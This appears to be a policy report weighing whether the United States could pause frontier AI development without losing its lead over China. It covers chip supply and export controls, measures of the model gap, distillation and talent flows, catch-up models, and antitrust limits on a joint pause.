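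Epoch AI thinks the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and they will probably use up the last of them this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while half of the total will use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year. On optimistic assumptions, it could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected 2028 output.

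Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that the main bottleneck was making the processors (Chan, 2026). American-led controls stop Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so the factories have to print the same layer several times with older machines, which ruins more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away. Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and traces the memory in each of Huawei's products, so memory is probably the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI expects the weakness of Huawei's processors to matter more by 2028.

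China is unlikely to close the gap in computing power with its own chips this decade if American companies keep buying chips at their present rate, but a pause could slow those purchases.

### Stopping training and stopping construction

During a ban on large training runs, companies can use their chips to serve customers or do safety research. The country would lose no computing power even in a three-year ban, provided that companies kept building computing capacity.

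Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2 percent of US GDP. Investors are funding much of this because they expect better models. If a ban on training made those models seem distant, companies might cancel data centers even though building them was still legal.

A halt to construction is harder to reverse because each part of the supply chain has its own delay. Epoch AI assumes that turning a silicon wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Most large data centers take roughly one to three years to build. xAI fitted out its first Memphis data center in about four months in 2024, but it used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines. Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. In 2024, the utility Dominion Energy warned developers in Northern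 Virginia that large data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

The Carnegie Endowment finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain them. A company that abandons a site may lose its permits and its place in the queue for power, and face more opposition when it tries again. A halt that let companies finish half-built sites and keep their grid connections would be much easier to reverse.

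### When the rival catches up

A stock of chips also loses value with age. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that developers kept using past generations of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. Older chips still work, but newer ones do far more computation with the same electricity.

Meanwhile the world is adding chips very quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put the growth of total capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed somewhat, to 2.6 times in the latest year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

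These figures allow a rough calculation of how long a lead would last. Let the leader start with 7.2 times the rival's computing power, the ratio of the American share to the Chinese one. The rest is assumed. The leader's purchases grew 2.5 times a year until it stopped buying, every chip lasts exactly four years, and the rival's stock is multiplied by *g* each year after allowing for its own worn-out chips. After *t* years, the leader's stock is

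7.2 × *s*(*t*)/*g*ᵗ

times the rival's, where *s*(*t*) is the share of the leader's chips still in use:

*s*(*t*) = (1 − 2.5^−(4−*t*))/(1 − 2.5^−4).

Because the leader's purchases had been growing fast, most of its chips are fairly new when it stops buying. It still has 96 percent of its chips after one year, 86 percent after two and 62 percent after three, but none after four.

| Yearly growth of the rival's stock | Leader's multiple after 1 year | Leader's multiple after 3 years | Rival draws level after |
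|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 5.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 years |
| 2 times | 3.5 | 0.55 | 2.5 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.8 | 0.28 | 2.0 years |

A one-year halt leaves the leader well ahead in every case. The result of a three-year halt depends on where the rival gets its chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would increase that by a little over 40 percent, and Huawei will struggle to sustain even that pace once the foreign memory runs out. Growth of 2 or 2.5 times a year would require large-scale imports, legal or not. The United States might therefore still be slightly ahead after a three-year halt if export controls are effective, but it would probably fall far behind if they are not.

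Chip wear matters most when the rival's computing power grows slowly. If chips lasted forever, a rival whose computing power grew by a factor of 1.5 a year would need 4.9 years to catch up instead of 3.2. For a rival growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, wear shortens the catch-up time by only about two months.

If the leader pauses training but keeps adding computing power, its lead in computing power need not shrink. If its stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a rival growing at the same rate stays the same multiple behind. With a rival growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, the leader's advantage widens from 7.2 times at the start to 12 times after one year and 33 times after three. However, continued building also creates a larger overhang when training resumes.

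### Getting the lead back

The growth that erodes a lead also makes it easier to rebuild, because the chips a leader fails to buy during a halt would soon have been a small part of its stock anyway. If a leader stops buying chips for a year and then immediately buys as many as it would have bought had it never stopped, it has 75 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had one year after resuming, and 90 percent after two. After a three-year halt, the figures are 62 and 86 percent. Against a rival whose computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, a leader that had fallen to 0.28 times the rival's computing power would be back to 4.4 times within a year of resuming.

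But the leader can recover this quickly only if suppliers have enough chips ready to sell and the leader has somewhere to install and power them. After a three-year halt, it would have to buy chips at nearly 16 times its earlier rate. Chipmakers would have that capacity only if demand from other customers, perhaps including the rival, had kept them expanding.

If the leader needs two years to restart construction, a one-year halt sets it back as much as a three-year halt with an immediate restart. Against a rival growing 1.5 times a year, its computing power falls to 1.3 times the rival's, compared with 4.6 times if it had restarted immediately. Against a rival growing 2.5 times a year, it falls to 0.28 times rather than 2.8 times. The restart delay can therefore matter more than the official length of the pause, and a government can shorten that delay by keeping sites, power connections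 and factories ready.

A country might also be forced to stop buying chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all AI computing power depends on a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan. A war there could stop both the United States and China from buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in semiconductor supply as America's, so such a halt would not necessarily favor China. But it would leave even the leader with aging chips it could not replace.

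### Chips nobody can take back

A government can change export rules quickly. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centers under a procedure that let it skip the usual public comment, and the new rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

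The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Chipmakers and data centers must check whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls their customers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sellers also need new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licenses.

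Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. The American government can order a data center to cut off a customer, but it can't retrieve a chip that is already in Inner Mongolia. The present rules restrict renting while allowing licensed sales of the H200, which makes more sense as a way to keep China away from the very best chips than as a way to preserve the ability to change course later.

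IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China that year and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a more advanced chip than the H200, the ratio would fall below 4. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that even H200 sales could significantly erode the American advantage. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that during a chip shortage, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies.

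Selling chips is strictly irreversible, but the effect fades if the seller keeps building. If the American stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a shipment's size relative to that stock falls to 40 percent of its initial value after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three, and by the fourth year the chips are nearly obsolete. If the United States stops building, the shipment keeps its full relative size, and the American chips age too. Export sales therefore do the most harm to a country that may later want to pause construction.

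Controls also have lasting effects. Chan argues that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed the government into an all-out effort to make its own chips, which could speed up that industry in the longer run. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. Huawei's engineers would keep the expertise they have gained even if the controls were relaxed now.

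Whether chip exports or China's own chip industry matters more depends on when the decisive period comes. Over the next two or three years, exported chips could add far more to China's computing power than its own factories can. If the decisive period is ten years away, chips exported today will be obsolete by then, and the strength of China's chip industry will matter much more.

### Doing more with fewer chips

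Carlsmith's catch-up calculation assumed that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every 8 months. That figure matches an Epoch AI estimate, cited in *Compute & Hardware*, based on models released up to 2023. Algorithms are probably improving faster now. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled since October 2025, and Cotra calculates that this requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If the 8-month rate held until October 2025, the computing power Anthropic needs for a given capability now halves about every three to four months.

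Algorithms that both sides use don't change the ratio of their computing power, so a country with seven times as much can still train a model seven times as large. But if the leader pauses training, a rival can catch up using new chips as well as better algorithms, and Carlsmith's calculation counts only the algorithms. The next table includes both. It shows how long a rival with 1/7.2 of the leader's computing power would take to match the leader's last model before the pause, if both devote the same share of their chips to their largest training run.

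| Yearly growth of the rival's stock | Computing power needed halves every 8 months | Computing power needed halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 23 months | 11 months |
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 8 months |

Adding chips during a pause in training does not stop a rival from catching up in models, because the leader is not using the new chips to train better ones. A leader that keeps building through a two-year pause would therefore probably lose its lead in models but enlarge its lead in chips. The 4-month column assumes that the rival can invent or copy improvements as fast as Anthropic makes them.

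Chinese laboratories have had good reason to look for such improvements. Chan says they developed models that activate only the relevant parts of the network, more efficient ways for a model to keep track of long texts, and less precise number formats that need less memory. Luong notes that some techniques DeepSeek helped popularize are now standard in leading models everywhere, so the leader also benefits from the follower's innovations.

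The training runs of 2025 show that a lead in chips is a poor measure of a lead in ability. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 8 months, a developer with a thirty-third of Grok 4's training computation should need more than three years to match it. Yet Chan put China's top models only "several months or more" behind the American frontier.

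## Talent, know-how and the spread of models

Chan's estimate of "several months or more" agrees with most attempts to measure how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, and every model to top it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Other measures make the gap look much smaller, and some commentators think it has closed.

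### How far behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

1/(1 + *e*^(δ − θ)).

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, then compares the new model with older ones.

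A developer that picks its own tests can hide most of a performance gap without misreporting anything. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, included two that were not public, and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems in one set of competition mathematics, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro solved 46 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent.

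CAISI's figures also show the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap.

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 seems to show hardly any gap between the best American and Chinese models. It uses Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 but by only 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026, according to *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026).

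The percentage means little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anything about the models. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. But most people's questions are not hard enough to reveal which model is better at research or hacking.

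### Months and points

A gap in months and a gap in points can move in opposite directions when the speed of progress changes. Suppose a follower's lag shrinks from seven months to five while progress doubles from 12 points a year to 24. The gap in points then grows from 7 to 10. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, described a recent Chinese model as fewer months behind than earlier ones, "but the months are denser now."

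The difference in test scores can also understate the gap in ability. Once the best models score close to 100 percent on a test, they have little room to improve, so a follower's score approaches theirs even if the follower is far behind on harder tasks.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap in scores at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October it was about 3 percent, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This warning and the score figures could both be right, since Ahmed measures the gap in time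 rather than scores.

A gap in months can be measured in two ways. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and gains 20 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower will need 12 months to reach the leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the six months the backward-looking gap and the 12 months the forward-looking gap. A lead, defined as the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, is forward-looking. Epoch AI and CAISI measure the backward-looking gap, which requires no forecast.

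### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. In Arena's blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. It also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

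*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by government testers a week later, found that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 could still do harm, since it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

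The analyst scaling01 made three different estimates of K3's lag. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights coding and short office-like tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. On the trends at the time, Chinese models would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organizations in April. This last figure comes closest to measuring a lead, but it is also the least certain.

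None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before anyone outside the company, and counting from that date adds six weeks to the forward-looking gap. Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the leading American companies were not releasing their most advanced models. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add another month. The public figures therefore probably understate the American lead, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

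### How the leader's knowledge reaches a follower

A leader can close some of the channels through which its knowledge spreads, but it can rarely recover what has already gone.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Can the leader stop more from leaving? | Can it undo past losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A finished model | Yes, by keeping later models closed | No |
| Publication | Methods and ideas | Yes, for its own research | No |
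| Distillation | Some of a model's skills | Partly, by blocking accounts | No |
| Theft | Weights or trade secrets | Partly, through better security | No |
| Movement of staff | Experience, including what nobody wrote down | Partly, through pay and working conditions | Sometimes, by hiring people back |

Open weights are the clearest case of irreversible spread, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall the published copies of an open one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones.

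Most leading open-weight models are now Chinese. Luong counts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family. An American laboratory that paused could therefore run and study any models its Chinese rivals published during the pause, which would make a lost lead easier to win back. But it could not count on this for long, because a Chinese company that took the lead would have more reason to keep its best model closed.

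A company that downloads or steals a model's weights can use and adapt the model at once, but it must still work out for itself much of how to make the next one. According to Luong, American laboratories guard their training methods, the design of their computing systems and the composition of their data as trade secrets.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can ask the stronger model for worked answers, extract its reasoning, use it to clean up other data, or have it grade the new model's attempts at difficult tasks. Companies commonly distill their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distill American models in breach of the owners' terms.

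Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of words). By comparison, DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training its R1 model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

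Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes. If an American company blocks the developer's account, it prevents further copying, but the developer keeps everything it has collected. CNAS notes that other Chinese developers can also distill from the first developer's model.

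American officials think distillation explains most of China's progress. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of distillation and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

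CNAS wants strong action against distillation but concedes that nobody has measured its effect. A clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Indirect evidence has more than one explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions, which would leave those answers out of K3's training data. That is plausible, but Moonshot included no cybersecurity tests among the 35 benchmarks it published for K3, so the company may have had other priorities.

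Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. McGuire says that it replaces only part of the training process, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that doing it at scale still takes a lot of computing power. But McGuire doubts that the United States can stop it completely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to coordinate their defenses, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), but each company sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its own systems.

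### Researchers and what they know

The United States has more AI researchers than any other country, and more still arrive than leave. But the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017 and by 80 percent in the past year, according to Stanford figures reported by Rogelberg. So the number was about 55 percent of its 2017 level a year ago and is 11 percent now. A government can change its visa rules quickly, but it may not be able to attract researchers who have already settled elsewhere.

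China depends less on American training than it once did. A 2025 Hoover Institution study, described by Rogelberg, found that nearly all of the people behind DeepSeek's five foundational papers had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. Researchers born in China still play a critical role in American AI, according to the summary of a New York Times article in CSET's *US crackdown threat could shake out China’s ‘distillation’ AI copycats* (2026). If they left, they would take their experience with them, and export rules could not bring it back.

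Whether a pause would drive researchers away probably depends on who else is pausing. If one laboratory stops alone, its staff can join a competitor nearby. If the whole country stops, they have to emigrate to keep doing the same work. If the United States and China pause together, they would have few places to go. Some would want to stay, since employees of several AI companies have asked for the means to slow down. No leading laboratory has taken a long pause, so there is no precedent for estimating how many people would leave.

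Differences in attrition rates matter more over several years than over one. A laboratory that lost 15 percent of its researchers each year and replaced none of them would keep 85 percent after one year and 61 percent after three. At 40 percent a year, it would keep 60 percent after one year and 22 percent after three.

A laboratory that loses people also loses their tacit knowledge, the skills they have never written down. An engineer may know from experience, for example, which early signs mean a training run will fail. Researchers who spend the pause doing safety work on existing models would keep many of their skills, but they would get less practice at running thousands of chips together for months. Luong notes that some of the hardware always breaks down during such runs.

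The American nuclear weapons program lost the know-how to make one of its own materials. When it wanted to make more of the material, a classified one called Fogbank, in the 2000s, it found that it had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew the process had left. Engineers needed years to work it out again. But a pause in AI would have to be very long to produce a similar loss, and a laboratory that expects to resume can keep its records.

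The history of xAI gives a better idea of how long rebuilding might take. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. A new company can therefore reach the frontier in about two years if it has plenty of money and chips and can hire experienced people. A laboratory restarting after a pause would still have its old code, records and models, so it should need less time. Its models could also do some of the work of staff who had left, since AI already does a large share of the research at leading laboratories.

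But xAI was catching up with companies that were still working, and it could learn from them. If every laboratory had paused, nobody would have a more advanced model to copy, and experienced people might be out of practice everywhere.

### If the leader stopped

If the leader stops, a follower that lags by seven months would catch up in seven months only if its speed did not depend on the leader.

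Suppose that a follower's progress comes partly from its own research, at a constant speed, and partly from copying, which is faster when the follower is further behind because there is more to copy. Measure progress in months of the leader's work, so that the leader's speed is 1. The follower's speed is then

*f* + *k* × gap,

where *f* is the speed of its own research and *k* is how readily it can copy. In a steady race, the follower settles at the gap where its speed is also 1. This gives a lag of

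*L* = (1 − *f*)/*k*,

and *f* is the share of the follower's progress that comes from its own research.

If the leader stops but the follower can go on copying its existing models and methods, copying gets slower as the gap closes. The follower draws level after

*T* = *L* × ln(1/*f*)/(1 − *f*).

If the leader also stops all copying, the follower needs *L*/*f* to catch up. The table applies this to a lag of seven months, and the last column shows the lead if the leader doubles its speed instead of stopping.

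| Share of the follower's progress from its own research | Draws level if the leader stops | Draws level if copying stops too | Lead if the leader doubles its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 7 months | Keeps growing |
| 50% | 9.7 months | 14 months | 10.5 months |
| 25% | 12.9 months | 28 months | 8.2 months |
| 10% | 17.9 months | 70 months | 7.4 months |

The measured seven-month lag is compatible with every row. After a two-year pause, a fully self-reliant follower would be 17 months of progress ahead, while one that got a quarter of its progress from its own research would be less than three months ahead.

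This weakens the claim that restraint loses the lead within months. It also makes two popular arguments hard to combine, that distillation is the core of China's AI strategy and that China would race ahead during an American pause. If the first is right, Chinese progress should slow considerably if American progress stopped, but the second requires Chinese developers to be able to do most of the work themselves.

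The claim that racing secures the lead has the opposite problem. A dependent follower speeds up when the leader does, so if only a quarter of its progress is its own, doubling the leader's speed lengthens the lead from 7 months to just 8.2. Halving *k*, the ease of copying, would lengthen it to 14 months without anyone racing. Racing more than doubles the capability gap in this example, which could be decisive if the leader had a way to make its advantage permanent, but it adds very little time to the lead. Racing lengthens the lead most against a self-reliant follower, which is also the kind that would catch up fastest during a pause.

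Nobody knows what *f* is for China. Chinese developers have stayed between four and 14 months behind since 2023, even though American companies have far more computing power. One would expect this if Chinese developers kept benefiting from copying, but it could also mean that they are very good at using limited computing power efficiently. scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. Distillation may be one reason, but scaling01 also suggests that catching up is easier because followers can see from the leading models which direction to take. A follower loses that guidance once it catches up.

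The share could also change during a pause, because a follower with less to copy has good reason to move people and chips into original research. How quickly it could do so is uncertain, and the researchers in Shanghai who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation.

The slower catch-up times also apply only if all the leading laboratories stop. If Anthropic paused alone, Chinese developers and Anthropic's other American competitors could go on copying OpenAI and Google. A laboratory that stops alone should therefore expect its lead to last about as long as the measured lag, or less if its closest rival is only weeks behind.

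## Policies meant to keep both options open

A government that cannot tell whether to race or hold back may look for a policy that lets it do either later. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned in 2004 that many decisions made in stages only look like options. Tewari (2026) summarizes their conditions for an option in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a paper on when companies should adopt AI. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a real decision at the end about whether to use the right. For example, a company that pays for a software trial has an option only if it would cancel after a bad result.

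### Racing first and pausing later

Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He most favors a pause in which the front-runner uses up its lead, partly because such a pause is unlikely to become permanent. But he concedes that a close race leaves little room for this, and that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

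Racing in order to pause later also uses up time that researchers could have spent preparing. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of its follower and 24 months of work away from a system it would want to pause on. If it doubles its speed, it gets there in 12 months. The copying model in the previous section gives how long it can then pause before the follower catches up, assuming the follower can keep copying.

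| Share of the follower's progress from its own research | Longest pause without racing | Longest pause after racing | Follower gets there if the leader doesn't race | Follower gets there if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 19 months | Month 31 | Month 31 |
| 50% | 9.7 months | 16.1 months | Month 33.7 | Month 28.1 |
| 25% | 12.9 months | 18 months | Month 36.9 | Month 30 |

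If the follower makes all its progress independently, a leader that races loses 12 months of preparation but can pause for 12 months longer. A follower that copies the leader arrives sooner, because racing gives it more to copy. If it makes only a quarter of its progress independently, the leader gives up 12 months of preparation for a pause that is about five months longer. Racing is then worthwhile only if a month of safety research on the finished system is worth more than 2.4 months of research beforehand, which would require a large "safety windfall" of the kind Bostrom expects.

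The table also assumes that the follower does not respond. If a self-reliant follower doubles its speed too, it covers the seven months of work between them in three and a half months and arrives in month 15.5 instead of month 31. Racing has then halved the pause the leader could have taken.

Commentators disagree about whether rivals do respond. Amodei says Anthropic tries to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, and that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and that a company can set a good example from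 second place.

A leader also has to stop when the time comes, which may be when its new system is most valuable and its rival is closing in. There is now some evidence that a leader will give up at least a little time. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January.

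Six weeks is about a fifth of American models' seven-month lead over Chinese ones, though Anthropic's American competitors may be much closer. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors for 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

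In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of self-improvement to become dangerous, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

Anthropic's January review is a real decision with a set date, but the company will be judging itself. If a leader is only 50 percent likely to pause when it should, it gains half as much from racing. A month of late safety work would then have to be worth almost five months of early work for racing to be worthwhile against the follower that does a quarter of its own research. The loss is limited only if no disaster happens before the pause begins.

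### Building the means to pause

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed preparing for a pause without yet deciding on one. Its *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up. The company promised to help build the systems developers would need to check on each other. If those systems existed, it expected to pause provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

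Favaro and Clark argued that a company that stopped alone would only change who was in front, without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. It might also let the least cautious developers catch up, which could leave everyone less safe. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The laboratories would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms inspection systems took decades to build.

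Preparation resembles what Tewari calls a pilot, a limited expense that gives a company an ability it would not get by waiting. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that ability exceeds the pilot's cost. In the base example, at a hazard of 0.3, holding is worth 53 more than racing. Suppose there is an even chance that the government will later want to hold, and that preparation raises its chance of being able to from 20 to 60 percent. Preparation is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 53, or about 11, even though the government may never use it.

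Bostrom warns that calls for a pause can draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify the race. If nobody heeds these calls and no catastrophe follows, people may also take later warnings less seriously.

Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was calling for a pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf added that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A pause that kept every company in place would benefit the leading one. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

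The suspicion is reasonable, but it bears more on who should control a pause than on whether anyone should prepare for one. Anthropic is not alone in wanting to prepare. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition for an international means of pacing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An outside body that decided when a pause began and ended would take that power away from Anthropic. The company has taken a step in this direction by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei compares these evaluators to the bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

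### Whether competitors may agree to stop

It may be illegal for American companies to use such brakes together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

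He compares several designs for a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The table also includes his suggestion that Congress could require developers to stop.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | The others may not follow |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Moderate | One company's failed test still halts the others |
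| The companies, by formal agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | A court may refuse to hear the safety argument |
| Congress, by law | Largely none | Congress has to act |

Companies can make a pause work by notifying each other, allowing inspections and punishing cheating, but these steps also leave the clear evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a risk of catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

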